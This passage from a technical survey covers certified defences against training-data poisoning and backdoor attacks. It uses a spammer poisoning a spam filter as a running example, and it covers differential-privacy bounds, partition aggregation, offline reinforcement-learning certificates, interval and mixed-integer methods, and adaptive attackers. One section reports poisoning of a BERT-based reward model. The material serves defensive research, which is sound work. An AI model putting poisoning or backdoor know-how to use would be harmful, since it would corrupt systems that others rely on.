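| Fixed prediction, two labels | e^(kε) · p < 1/2 | "Block" remains the most probable verdict |

Both cost ratios come from the 2019 theorem of Ma and colleagues. For success, the cost is −1 when the message gets through and 0 when the filter blocks it. J(D) is −0.01, and the theorem gives J(D′) ≥ −0.0272, so the message gets through in at most 2.7% of runs. For failure, the cost is 1 when the filter blocks the message and 0 when it doesn't. J(D) is 0.99, and J(D′) is at least 0.99/e, or 0.364, so the filter blocks the message in at least 36.4% of runs and passes it in at most 63.6%.

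The spammer has the same goal under either cost, and both limits are correct. A defender who calculated only the limit on failure would badly overestimate the danger.

### Total variation distance

The additive bound uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (Ding, He and Zhu, 2026) derives a limit on this distance for datasets that differ in several items. The paper uses the limit to show how inaccurate private synthetic data must sometimes be, but it also applies to poisoning.

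Take any set of filters, and let b be its probability on clean data and a its probability after the attack. Group privacy gives a ≤ e^(kε) · b, and subtracting b from both sides gives

a − b ≤ (e^(kε) − 1) · b.

Group privacy also covers the filters outside the set, whose probabilities are 1 − b and 1 − a. From 1 − b ≤ e^(kε) · (1 − a) it follows that

a − b ≤ (e^(kε) − 1) · (1 − a).

Adding the two inequalities gives 2(a − b) ≤ (e^(kε) − 1) · (1 − (a − b)), and solving for a − b gives

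a − b ≤ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1) = tanh(kε/2).

For ten changes at ε = 0.1, the additive bound is tanh(0.5), or 0.462. The attack can therefore add at most 46.2 percentage points to the backdoor's success rate of 1%.

The limit on probabilities also gives a limit on expected costs (own derivation). As in the 2019 proof, the expected cost is the lowest possible cost plus the area under the curve of tail probabilities. At each threshold, poisoning can change the curve's height by at most the total variation distance. The curve has width R, so the area changes by at most R times that distance.

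When δ is above zero, Ding and colleagues multiply the limit by 1 + 2δ/(e^ε − 1). In the example, δ = 0.00001 raises the limit by about 0.01 percentage points. As ε approaches zero, the limit approaches kδ, the linear growth that Jeff Wu wanted in 2017. For a single change, *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) had already given the same limit in another form, δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

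Total variation distance also determines how well anyone can detect the attack from the finished filter. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) explains that the smallest possible sum of a test's false-alarm rate and missed-attack rate is one minus this distance. In the example, that sum is at least 53.8%, compared with 100% for blind guessing. Private training therefore limits the damage from ten false reports but also makes them hard to detect by inspecting the filter.

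### Why ratios suit rare harms

The three limits depend differently on how often the backdoor would succeed without an attack. The next table again assumes ten changes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and caps each limit at 100%.

| Success rate on clean data | Limit from ratio on success | Limit from ratio on failure | Additive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 63.6% | 47.2% |
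| 10% | 27.2% | 66.9% | 56.2% |
| 26.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 81.6% | 96.2% |
| 90% | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

Differential privacy limits each outcome's probability to a multiple of its probability on clean data, so a very unlikely outcome stays unlikely. The additive bound allows every outcome the largest increase that differential privacy permits for any of them. With these settings, that increase is about 46 percentage points, for an outcome whose probability can rise from 26.9% to 73.1%. The additive bound therefore allows an outcome with a clean probability of 0.01% to gain 46 points, which differential privacy rules out.

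The additive bound and the two ratios give the same limit at a clean success rate of 1/(1 + e^(kε)) (own derivation). Below that rate the ratio on success gives the lowest limit, and above it the ratio on failure does. When δ = 0 and the defender knows the clean success rate, the additive bound therefore never gives a lower limit than the better of the two ratios. It is useful when the defender doesn't know that rate, or when the learner has no ratio guarantee.

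A positive δ weakens the advantage for very rare harms. With δ = 0.00001, group privacy adds about 0.016 percentage points to the limit for ten changes. This hardly matters if the clean success rate is 1%, but if the clean rate is one in a million, the limit becomes 0.017%, more than 160 times the clean rate. A defender who wants a strong ratio guarantee against a rare harm therefore needs a δ well below that harm's clean probability.

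The cost ratio also applies to costs with no upper limit, provided δ = 0. The additive bound gives no guarantee for such costs, because R is infinite.

### Changes needed and verdicts that stay the same

Solving one of these bounds for k gives an attack size, and a weaker bound gives a smaller one. Suppose the spammer wants the backdoor to work in half of all training runs. The ratio bound on success requires e^(0.1k) to be at least 50, so the spammer needs at least 40 changes. The ratio bound on failure gives a minimum of 7 changes, and the additive bound gives 11. All three are valid lower bounds, so the defender can use the largest.

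Under the fixed-prediction criterion, "block" has 99% of the expected vote on clean data and keeps its majority as long as "let through" stays below 50%. The ratio on success guarantees that no attack with up to 39 changes can alter the verdict. For ten changes, the additive bound also guarantees this, because it limits "let through" to 47.2% of the expected vote, but the ratio on failure doesn't.

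The general formula of Xie and colleagues certifies only 22 changes here. At 23 changes, the lowest possible share for "block" (about 9.9%) is below the highest possible share for "let through" (about 10.0%), so the formula can't certify that many. These two values can't occur together, because with only two labels the shares must add up to 100%.

The same correction improves a two-label example from federated learning (own derivation). With ε = 0.4, δ = 0.0029 and average confidences of 90% and 10%, Xie and colleagues' formula guarantees the prediction against two malicious users. Checking only whether the less likely label can reach 50% extends the guarantee to three. All three of their main tasks had two labels, so some of their certificates were probably smaller than necessary.

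Fixed predictions and cost bounds also differ when applied to a list of messages. Levine and Feizi note that certified accuracy gives the attacker a new budget for each test input. An expected cost averaged over the messages instead measures the effect of one poisoned dataset on all of them, but the average can hide a complete failure on a few messages, which separate certificates would reveal.

### Choosing the zero point and the range

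The two ratio limits differ only because the two costs have different zero points. Subtracting 1 from the failure cost, which is 0 or 1, turns it into the success cost, which is −1 or 0. This leaves the spammer's preferences unchanged but lowers the limit from 63.6% to 2.7%. Adding 1 instead makes the cost either 1 or 2, with an average of 1.99 on clean data. The theorem then guarantees an average of at least 1.99/e, or 0.73, after the attack, which was already certain because this cost is never below 1.

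More generally, adding a positive constant c to a non-negative cost lowers the guaranteed minimum on the original scale by c · (1 − e^(−kε)) (own derivation). The additive bound doesn't change, because the constant cancels in the difference between J(D) and J(D′).

Rescaling the costs has the opposite effect, changing the additive bound but not the ratio bound. Suppose the service values each successful fraud at $500 instead of 1. Both sides of the ratio inequality grow by a factor of 500, so the attack can still multiply the expected loss by at most 2.72. But the amount it can add rises from 0.46 to $231. An additive bound therefore means little unless the defender also gives the range of possible costs.

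For a rare harm, the defender should set the cost to zero when the attack achieves nothing, and make it more negative as the harm grows. The ratio then limits how many times larger the expected harm can become. If the harm also has a maximum, the defender can calculate both ratios from a single number, h, the expected harm as a share of that maximum. After k changes, this share is at most the smaller of

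e^(kε) · h and 1 − e^(−kε) · (1 − h).

Shifting or rescaling the original cost doesn't alter h, as long as the defender shifts or rescales its endpoints too (own derivation).

The endpoints should come from the definition of the cost or from hard limits on the model's output. The largest loss seen in experiments isn't a safe choice, because a poisoned model's loss might exceed it. An unnecessarily wide range keeps the guarantee valid but makes it looser. If a loss can't exceed 5 and the defender sets the maximum at 50, the additive allowance in the example rises from 2.3 to 23.

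### An additive guarantee without a ratio

Some learners have a strong additive guarantee but no useful cost ratio. Suppose the service trains N models by partition aggregation, but picks one at random for each message instead of taking a vote.

The expected cost is then the average of the N models' costs. Since k insertions or deletions change at most k models, and each model's cost can change by at most R, the average changes by at most kR/N (own derivation). If ten of 1,000 models let the triggered message through, the backdoor succeeds 1% of the time. Ten insertions or deletions can raise this to at most 2%.

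No ratio holds in general. If none of the 1,000 models lets the message through, a single inserted report may change one of them so that it does. The success rate then rises from zero to 0.1%, which is not a multiple of zero. A ratio on failure can also be violated, because if only one model blocks a message, changing that model may reduce the blocking rate from 0.1% to zero.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes the same random choice in terms of privacy. For k changed parts, the smallest possible δ is k/N at every ε ≥ 0, whereas with most noisy learners a larger ε allows a smaller δ. The theorem also counts a substitution as one change. With the hash of Levine and Feizi, however, an altered item may move from one part to another, which changes both, so the limit for k substitutions is 2k/N.

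*Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) treats total variation as a guarantee in its own right, requiring that one change move the output distribution by at most a stated distance, η. These distances add up along a chain of single changes, so k changes move the distribution by at most kη (own derivation). For the random choice among N models, η is 1/N. A differentially private learner with δ = 0 would need an ε of about 0.002 to guarantee the same η as a random choice among 1,000 models. Differential privacy implies a bound on total variation, but *Picture the Epsilon* notes that a small total variation distance does not by itself prove differential privacy.

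Which learner has the better guarantee depends on how rare the harm is. When the clean success rate is 1%, the random choice among 1,000 models limits it to 2% after ten changes, compared with 2.7% for the noisy learner with ε = 0.1. When the clean rate is 0.1%, the limits are 1.1% for the random choice and 0.27% for the noisy learner. The two limits are equal at a clean rate of about 0.58%.

The comparison leaves out accuracy. Dividing 10,000 reports among 1,000 models gives each model only ten, which is probably far too few to train a useful spam filter. Picking one model also gives much less protection than having the same models vote. If 990 of them block the message and ten let it through, up to 489 insertions or deletions cannot change the result of the vote.

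### A learner that ignores its data

A filter that ignores its training reports has a perfect cost ratio. J(D′) equals J(D) for every poisoned dataset, no attack has any effect however many changes it makes, and every prediction stays the same. On all four criteria, a filter that blocks all mail would therefore rank above any filter that learns.

The guarantees for this filter still hold, because a fixed set of rules is immune to false reports. A service with good rules may also have little reason to learn from its users. However, resistance to poisoning does not measure a filter's overall quality.

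For fixed predictions, certified accuracy largely solves the problem, because wrong predictions don't count towards it. A filter that blocks everything scores only 50% on a test set that is half spam, however large the attack is.

The cost criteria similarly need a bound on the harm to honest mail. Multiplying out the ratio already identifies a coin-tossing filter as poor, because its backdoor succeeds 50% of the time with or without an attack. But a filter that blocks everything still scores perfectly. If the noisy filter wrongly blocks 2% of honest mail on clean data, ten changes can raise this to at most 5.4%. This limit and the 2.7% limit on the backdoor both hold for every permitted dataset, so the spammer can't exceed one by targeting the other.

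### The one model in use

A 2.7% limit on the backdoor's success could mean that 2.7% of training runs produce a filter that passes the triggered message every time. The limit is an average over training runs, so it doesn't protect a service that trains a single filter and gets one of these. The objection applies to cost ratios and additive bounds, and to any attack size derived from them.

The defender can respond by bounding the chance of a bad filter directly. Suppose the trigger works on a share of messages that varies from filter to filter and averages 1% when the training data is clean. After ten changes to the data, the average is at most 2.7%, so at most 5.4% of training runs can produce a filter that passes half or more of the triggered messages. If clean training produces such a filter in only 0.1% of runs, applying the differential privacy guarantee to that event lowers the limit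 to 0.27%, while the additive bound would allow 46.3%.

Even a small chance that the backdoor works adds up if the service retrains every week. With fresh noise each time and at most ten changes in any week's data, the chance that it works in at least one week of a year can be as high as 76% (own derivation), compared with 41% without an attack. The risk builds up faster if the service picks a new model for every message. At a success rate of 2% per message, a spammer who sends 50 copies has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

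These averages also assume that the spammer can't see the random draw before choosing what to change. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows how to convert a learner with an error guarantee against attackers who can't see its random bits into one with the same guarantee against attackers who can. If training on one dataset makes the new learner more likely to err on a test input than training on another, every random draw that leads to an error with the second dataset also leads to one with the first.

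For a filter with two verdicts, a random threshold has this property (own derivation). The service draws a number u between 0 and 1 and lets a message through only if the share of possible filters that would let it through is greater than u. Ten changes can't raise the triggered message's share above 2.7%, so even a spammer who knows u can succeed only if u is below 0.027, which has a probability of 2.7%. However, the service has to train many filters to estimate the share.

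Setting u to 0.5 turns this into a majority vote, and the triggered message then fails whenever its share stays below half. A fixed-prediction certificate therefore avoids the objection if the service uses the vote, apart from any sampling error in estimating the vote shares, which partition aggregation does not have. The objection still applies if the service certifies the vote but deploys a single randomly trained filter.

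### Clean data the defender never sees

The 2.7% limit holds if the backdoor would have worked 1% of the time on clean data. A defender who has only the poisoned data may not be able to check that rate.

For a known message, the defender can estimate J(D′) by training repeatedly on the data at hand. If those data are within ten changes of the clean data, the ratio also bounds the result on the clean data. For example, if the message gets through in 1% of runs, the rate on clean data would be between 0.37% and 2.7%. Any other dataset that the spammer could have produced with ten changes is within 20 changes of the defender's data, so the message would get through in at most 7.4% of runs on that dataset (own derivation).

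A secret trigger is harder to deal with, because the defender doesn't know the cost function and can't estimate J(D) or J(D′). Tests with other triggers on a small trusted dataset may suggest a value for J(D), but the spammer may have chosen an unusually effective trigger. This objection applies most strongly to cost ratios. An attack size for multiplying the success rate by a given factor still holds when δ = 0, since it doesn't depend on J(D), but an attack size for reaching a particular rate, such as 50%, depends on J(D).

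The additive bound still limits how much the attack can increase the backdoor's success rate. At ε = 0.1, it allows an increase of up to 46 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. If one of 1,000 models is chosen at random, ten insertions or deletions can raise the success rate of any trigger, known or unknown, by at most one percentage point.

The defender can check whether a prediction is fixed without knowing J(D) or the trigger, by counting the votes when a message arrives. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions alike, so the number of changes between the clean and poisoned data is the same in both directions, and a certificate calculated from the poisoned data also covers the clean data. If the vote is close, the defender can hold the message for checking, even without knowing that it contains a trigger.

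## 2024 to 2026: bounds on reward, loss and other whole-model objectives

Suppose a spammer can add ten false reports, and the mail service tests its filter on 100 fraudulent messages. Getting any one message through takes a different set of ten reports. No message then has a certificate for ten changes, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But the spammer can get only one message through, so the filter still catches 99. Adding up the separate certificates treats the attacker as if they could use 100 poisoned datasets at once.

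A bound on the average cost over all the messages avoids this problem, as the 2017 certificates' bound on average loss did. Researchers also returned to such objectives because certificates for separate decisions don't directly limit how badly a whole run can go when a program plays a game or drives a car. Such a program makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it meets later.

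### Reward in place of attack cost

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from recordings of earlier behaviour. Each recording, called a trajectory, contains many transitions, each consisting of a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. An attacker who poisons the recordings usually wants the trained policy to earn little, so the total reward takes the place of the attack cost.

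*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provided the first practical certificates for this setting. It adapted partition aggregation, training one policy on each part of the data and letting the policies vote on every action. Suppose 50 policies control a car, and in some situation 30 vote to brake, 15 to steer and 5 to accelerate. An attacker would have to change at least eight trajectories to make the car steer, and at least 13 to make it accelerate.

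Wu and colleagues bounded the total reward by searching a tree of possible games. For a given attack size, the search finds the actions the attacker could force in each situation and follows all of them. The lowest total reward on any branch is the bound. They also tried combining the policies' votes over several recent time steps. This helped in the Atari game Freeway, where the best action changes slowly, but generally not in Breakout or a driving simulator.

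COPA's reward bound requires a finite list of actions and a game without randomness, and its search tree can grow exponentially with the length of the game. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report that COPA could cover only 400 of Freeway's usual 2,000 steps and 75 of Breakout's 600. They replaced the tree search with differential privacy, which also works for games with randomness and for continuous actions.

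Liu and colleagues defined two guarantees against attacks of up to r changes. The policy-level guarantee is a lower bound on the expected total reward after any such attack. The action-level guarantee is that the chosen action in a given situation stays the same. The second is a certified prediction, and they obtained it by comparing vote shares, as in their 2023 work on classifiers.

They also distinguished an attacker who alters individual transitions after the data are collected from one who interferes during collection. In the second case, a single altered action can affect everything that follows, so the guarantee has to count whole trajectories. For the first attacker, they clipped the gradients from single transitions and added noise to them. For the second, they clipped each trajectory's contribution, as federated learning clips each user's update.

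### Two bounds on expected reward

Let X be the total reward in one game, and suppose it always lies between 0 and b. J(D) is its average over the randomness of training and of the game. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for all r changes together, the 2019 bound applies with reward as the cost:

J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(D) − bδ).

The second bound starts from the same Rényi inequality as the 2023 certificates for classifiers. If the divergence of order α is at most ρ for the r changes together, then for every threshold t

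Pr[X > t on D] ≤ (e^ρ · Pr[X > t on D′])^β, where β = (α − 1)/α.

Integrating the right-hand side gives the area under a curve of probabilities raised to the power β. Because β is less than 1, the average of such powers is at most the average probability raised to the same power. The average of Pr[X > t on D′] over thresholds from 0 to b is J(D′)/b, so

J(D)/b ≤ (e^ρ · J(D′)/b)^β.

Solving for J(D′) gives

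J(D′) ≥ b · e^(−ρ) · (J(D)/b)^(α/(α−1)).

The exponent is above 1, so the bound falls faster than in proportion when the clean reward is low.

Suppose the expected reward on clean data is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. Training consists of a single step with Gaussian noise, and the poisoned trajectories can shift the result by at most half the noise's standard deviation. The Rényi divergence is then at most α/8 at every order α, and the same noise also satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs:

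| Privacy guarantee for all r changes | Lower bound on expected reward |
|---|---|
| ε = 2, δ = 0.00001 | e^(−2) × (0.5 − 0.00001) = 0.068 |
| α = 3.4, ρ = 0.425 | e^(−0.425) × 0.5^(3.4/2.4) = 0.245 |
| ε = 0.5, δ = 0.053 | e^(−0.5) × (0.5 − 0.053) = 0.271 |

The Rényi bound is much better than the bound from the first (ε, δ) pair, which uses a δ as small as those common in privacy work. But a pair with a much larger δ gives a better bound than both, so a single pair is not enough to judge the (ε, δ) bound.

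Liu and colleagues found that Rényi privacy gave larger certificates than (ε, δ) privacy in all their experiments. In Freeway with the most noise, Rényi privacy certified actions against an average of 102.4 changed trajectories, compared with 20.0 for (ε, δ) privacy. However, they derived the (ε, δ) pairs from the Rényi guarantee, and this conversion usually gives looser pairs than an exact calculation.

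### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers

Both guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.001, is the permitted chance that sampling error makes the estimate of the clean reward, or of the vote shares, too favourable. It is separate from the privacy parameter δ. The reward bound applies to an average over training runs, so it does not guarantee that 99.9% of trained policies will earn at least the stated reward, and the one policy in use may earn much less.

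To estimate the clean reward, they trained 50 policies and had each play ten games. For 500 independent games, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts the true distribution of rewards within √(ln(2/0.001)/1000), or about 0.087, of the observed one at every threshold. An observed average of 0.5 then guarantees a true average of at least 0.413. Using 0.413 instead of 0.5 lowers the Rényi bound in the table from 0.245 to 0.187. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for this correction and would raise the estimate instead.)

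The 500 games were not independent, because ten games by the same policy share one training run. In a game without randomness, all ten would be identical. With 50 independent results instead of 500, the margin grows to 0.276 and the bound that the inequality supports drops to 0.079.

### Results in three games

The experiments used Freeway, Breakout and Half Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Each dataset had two million transitions, divided into 976 trajectories for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for Half Cheetah. The learning algorithms were DQN and C51 for the two Atari games and IQL for the robot, whose actions vary continuously. The next table shows the action-level results for DQN against changed trajectories, with COPA's basic voting method for comparison:

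| Game | Training | Average reward | Changes certified, average action | Changes certified, best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 37 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |
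| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

Without noise, the average rewards were 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout. Liu and colleagues describe their certificates as about five times larger than COPA's, comparing the best actions at similar rewards (the rows with noise 2 for Freeway and 1.5 for Breakout). For the average action in Breakout, their certificate was only slightly larger, at 7.6 compared with COPA's 6.6.

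COPA counts a replaced trajectory as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one. Their certificates should probably be halved for replacements, for the same reason as the federated certificates of Xie and colleagues. They cite their 2023 paper for the guarantee covering several changes. If they reused its faulty group-privacy formula, that also makes the certificates too large.

At the policy level, the expected reward in Freeway falls by no more than 50% with up to 7.17% of the training trajectories poisoned, or 70 out of 976. For Breakout the limit is 2.05%, or about 75 trajectories. The comparison figure for COPA is 0.008%, but 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory, so that figure must refer to a dataset of a different size. COPA also bounds the reward of one particular shortened game, not an average over whole games. The 900-fold difference between the percentages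 is therefore a poor measure of how much better the newer method is.

Liu and colleagues compared the bound for Half Cheetah with two actual attacks, using a policy that earned 87.0 on clean data with noise 2. One attack replaced rewards in the training data with random numbers, and the other reversed the rewards' signs.

| Poisoned trajectories | Guaranteed reward | Average reward, random rewards | Average reward, reversed rewards |
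|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.76 | 79.73 | 68.49 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.17 | 75.94 | 60.97 |

Neither attack came close to the bound, but both altered only the rewards in the chosen trajectories. The guarantee also covers attackers who alter the situations and actions.

### Intervals around every reachable model

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which bounds a whole model without random noise. The method computes an interval for every parameter throughout training, wide enough to contain every value the attacker could cause.

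Training starts from known values, so each parameter's interval starts as a single point. At every step, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest average gradient that the permitted changes could produce. Suppose a batch has 100 reports, each with a gradient of 0.2 for some parameter. The attacker can replace two of them, and clipping keeps every gradient between −1 and 1. The average gradient then lies between (98 × 0.2 − 2)/100 = 0.176 and (98 × 0.2 + 2)/100 = 0.216. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter falls by between 0.0176 and 0.0216, so its interval is now 0.004 wide.

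At the next step, the gradients depend on parameters that could lie anywhere in their intervals. The algorithm must therefore also bound the gradients of the clean reports, and the intervals usually widen as training continues. If the attacker can alter items only slightly, the method needs no clipping and leaves ordinary training unchanged.

The defender can use the final intervals to bound three kinds of objective. For an untargeted attack, the objective is the average loss on a chosen dataset. For a targeted attack, it is the share of predictions outside a set that the defender considers safe. In a driving system, for example, the defender might consider it safe to mistake a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse. For a backdoor attack, the attacker may also alter the test inputs within set limits.

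The guarantee covers every permitted dataset and every model inside the intervals. Many of those models are impossible in practice, because under the calculation the attacker can choose the worst items for each parameter separately. Sosnin and colleagues then bounded the loss on each test input separately and added the results, so the worst-case model could differ from one input to the next. Their whole-model bounds therefore overstate what one attacker can do, for the same reason as the certificates in the opening example.

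The experiments used small networks or retrained only part of a larger one. One network predicted household electricity use with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Another classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. Only the 100-unit layer was retrained, to recognise an additional disease. If the attacker could only alter labels, about 600 poisoned scans in a batch of 6,000 were enough to bring the certified accuracy down to the level before retraining. The third network had four convolutional layers and predicted steering angles from road images. Only its fully connected layers were retrained, on video with difficult lighting.

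The attack size in these tests applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. The intervals widen at every step, so useful bounds often require large batches and few passes through the data. The intervals also tend to widen quickly with network depth. In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, partition aggregation with 3,000 models was never worse than the interval method, which trains only one model.

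Sosnin and colleagues state that certified training typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but their measurements range from 1.3 times as long for the steering network to nearly ten times for the retinal scans. Their later paper, *Abstract Gradient Training*, extends the method to differential privacy and to machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training items from a model. It also tightens the intervals with mixed-integer programming, which solves optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers.

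### Exact answers for small models

Tighter intervals at each step still allow combinations of parameters that no attack can produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the whole training run as a single optimisation problem. Each training item has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the item and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attack size. Equations link the altered data to every gradient, parameter update and test prediction.

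The objective can be the total number of errors on the test set. A single poisoned dataset has to cause all of those errors, so the bound doesn't add up the effects of attacks that couldn't happen together.

While it runs, the solver tightens a lower and an upper bound on the most damage any attack can do. Each solution it finds is an actual attack, and the most damaging one so far sets the lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, that attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound still holds but may be higher than the true maximum.

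Sosnin and colleagues tested the method only on models with a single linear layer, and allowed the solver one hour for each problem:

| Dataset | Task | Training items | Test items | Largest attack described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Two kinds of flower | 80 | 20 | 8 items replaced |
| Diabetes | Progress of the disease | 320 | 89 | 50 target values altered |
| Halfmoons | Two artificial classes | 100 | 40 | Flipped labels, exact below 6 |

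The diabetes attack was designed to produce a high total loss throughout training, and the altered values made the loss oscillate instead of settling. On Halfmoons, the solver found provably optimal attacks for up to five flipped labels. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip exactly four labels out of 100, and about 75 million ways to flip five. Earlier interval methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting tested, partly because these datasets are much smaller than the ones those methods were designed for.

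An exact certificate applies to one set of starting values and one order of the training data, and each poisoned item must take the place of the original in that order. The certificate does not cover retraining with a different random seed, where the worst case could be better or worse.

### Attackers who adapt during learning

In a training run with no randomness, an attacker who knows everything in advance gains nothing by watching, because they can predict every step and prepare the whole attack beforehand. But an online learner updates its model as new data arrive, and the attacker doesn't know which honest items will come next. An attacker who sees the current model before choosing what to send may therefore do more harm than one who must choose all the poisoned items at the start.

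*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage a dynamic attacker can do. At each step, the learner receives one item, which comes from the attacker with a fixed probability and from the clean distribution otherwise. The attacker sees every earlier model and may send anything from a permitted set. The attacker tries to maximise the model's loss averaged over an indefinitely long period, so the certificate must be an upper bound on this average.

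The proof gives every model θ a score, λ(θ). Suppose B is a number such that, for every current model and every item the attacker could send,

(current loss) + (expected score of the next model) − (current score) ≤ B.

Summing this inequality over T steps cancels all the scores except the first and the last, so the total expected loss is at most T · B plus the difference between these two scores. If the scores stay bounded, this difference divided by T becomes negligible as T grows, so the long-run average loss is at most B. Any suitable choice of λ gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for the one that makes B smallest.

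For example, a learner estimates an average whose true value is 0 by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new number. Honest numbers have a variance of 1. Each number has a 5% chance of coming from an attacker, who can send anything from −3 to 3. The loss is the squared error. Without an attack, the long-run loss is 0.053. An attacker who always sends 3 raises it to 0.095. One who watches the estimate can do more harm by sending 3 when it is above zero and −3 when it is below. With λ(θ) = 6.6 · θ², the smallest valid B is 0.124, so no strategy can push the long-run loss above that.

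Bose and colleagues showed how to use quadratic scores to compute such bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. For the classifiers, they bounded the hinge loss. They tested the classifier bounds on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the items poisoned. Every attack they tried, including two that used the current model to design each poisoned item, caused less loss than the certified bound.

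They also used the certificates to design learners. Computing a certificate requires the clean distribution, which an online learner doesn't know in advance. They therefore chose the learning rate and regularisation strength on related tasks, by minimising the clean loss plus a multiple of the certified loss. To choose settings for telling 1 from 7, for example, they used other digit pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8.

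Another experiment tested reward models, which developers use to train language models on human feedback. The reward model was a linear function of features from the language model BERT, and the data were ratings of the helpfulness and correctness of a set of responses. The model was vulnerable to adaptive attacks when its settings were poorly chosen, and more robust under settings with lower certificates.

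A bound on the long-run average allows short periods of heavy damage. If the loss is 10 for one day in every hundred and zero otherwise, the average is 0.1. The bound also depends on the attacker's share of the incoming data, so a certificate calculated for 5% does not cover a spammer who opens enough new accounts to send 10% of the reports.

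## 2026: tighter bounds from the full privacy profile

The three lower bounds on expected reward for a single noisy training step, 0.068, 0.245 and 0.271, all assume the same Gaussian noise. They differ because each uses only part of the noise's privacy guarantee. The best possible bound for this example is 0.309. Two papers from 2026 show how to calculate such bounds for whole training procedures: *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, posted by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues in May, and a paper by Rose and Oprea from October.

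### What a single pair leaves out

Suppose a learner outputs the number of spam reports containing "refinance", plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. Inserting or deleting one report changes the count by at most 1. This learner is (0.16, 0.00001)-differentially private. It also satisfies differential privacy with the pairs (0.05, 0.0043) and (0, 0.02), and with infinitely many others.

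Privacy engineers would normally report the first pair, because δ may be the chance that somebody's record leaks outright. A defender against poisoning has less reason to require a tiny δ. If the attack cost lies between 0 and 1, accepting a δ of 0.02 lowers the bound by at most 0.02 and removes the factor e^ε.

Group privacy then loosens the bound a second time. It applies the guarantee for one change k times, each time assuming the worst effect the pair permits. But the models that lose the most probability at the first change may not be those that lose the most at the tenth. Comparing the clean data directly with the data after all k changes avoids this second loosening.

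### Three descriptions of the same limit

The hockey-stick divergence measures how far one distribution exceeds a multiple of another. For distributions P and Q,

HS(P‖Q) = ∑ max(0, P(y) − e^ε · Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y, and an integral replaces it for continuous outputs. Suppose training on clean data produces a strict, ordinary or lax filter with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training on poisoned data produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. At ε = 0, only the strict filter has an excess, and the divergence is 0.2. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.134, and at ε = 0.5 only 0.005. These are the smallest values of δ for which the differential privacy inequality holds between the two distributions in this direction, because the worst set of outcomes consists of exactly those with an excess.

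The privacy profile, δ(ε), is the largest hockey-stick divergence over all permitted pairs of datasets. It gives the δ a defender must accept for each choice of ε.

The trade-off function describes the same limit as a guessing game. Someone sees the finished filter and has to guess whether the training data were clean or poisoned. For each false-alarm rate α, the function f(α) gives a lower limit on the rate of missed attacks, however clever the guesser is. If training ignores the data, f(α) = 1 − α, which is the result of blind guessing. Dong, Roth and Su built a definition of privacy on this function in 2019, and showed how to convert it to a privacy profile and back when the relation between datasets is symmetric. Saxena and colleagues extended the conversion to one-way relations, such as "D′ is D with ten items deleted". Their formula for recovering the trade-off function is

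f(α) = max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − α).

### The best bound for a cost between 0 and 1

Let δ(ε) now be the profile for all k changes together. Integrating the tail inequality over thresholds from 0 to 1, as in the 2019 proof, gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′) + δ(ε). This holds for every ε, so the defender can use whichever value gives the highest bound:

J(D′) ≥ max over ε of e^(−ε) · (J(D) − δ(ε)).

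The right-hand side is the trade-off function at α = 1 − J(D). To see why, suppose the guesser answers "clean" with probability C. Its false-alarm rate is then 1 − J(D), and its missed-attack rate is J(D′).

Several earlier criteria are special cases. Setting ε to zero gives an additive bound, because δ(0) is the total variation distance. A positive ε gives the cost ratio with its correction for δ. A negative ε gives a ratio bound on the opposite cost, 1 − C. The defender therefore no longer has to try the ratios on success and failure separately.

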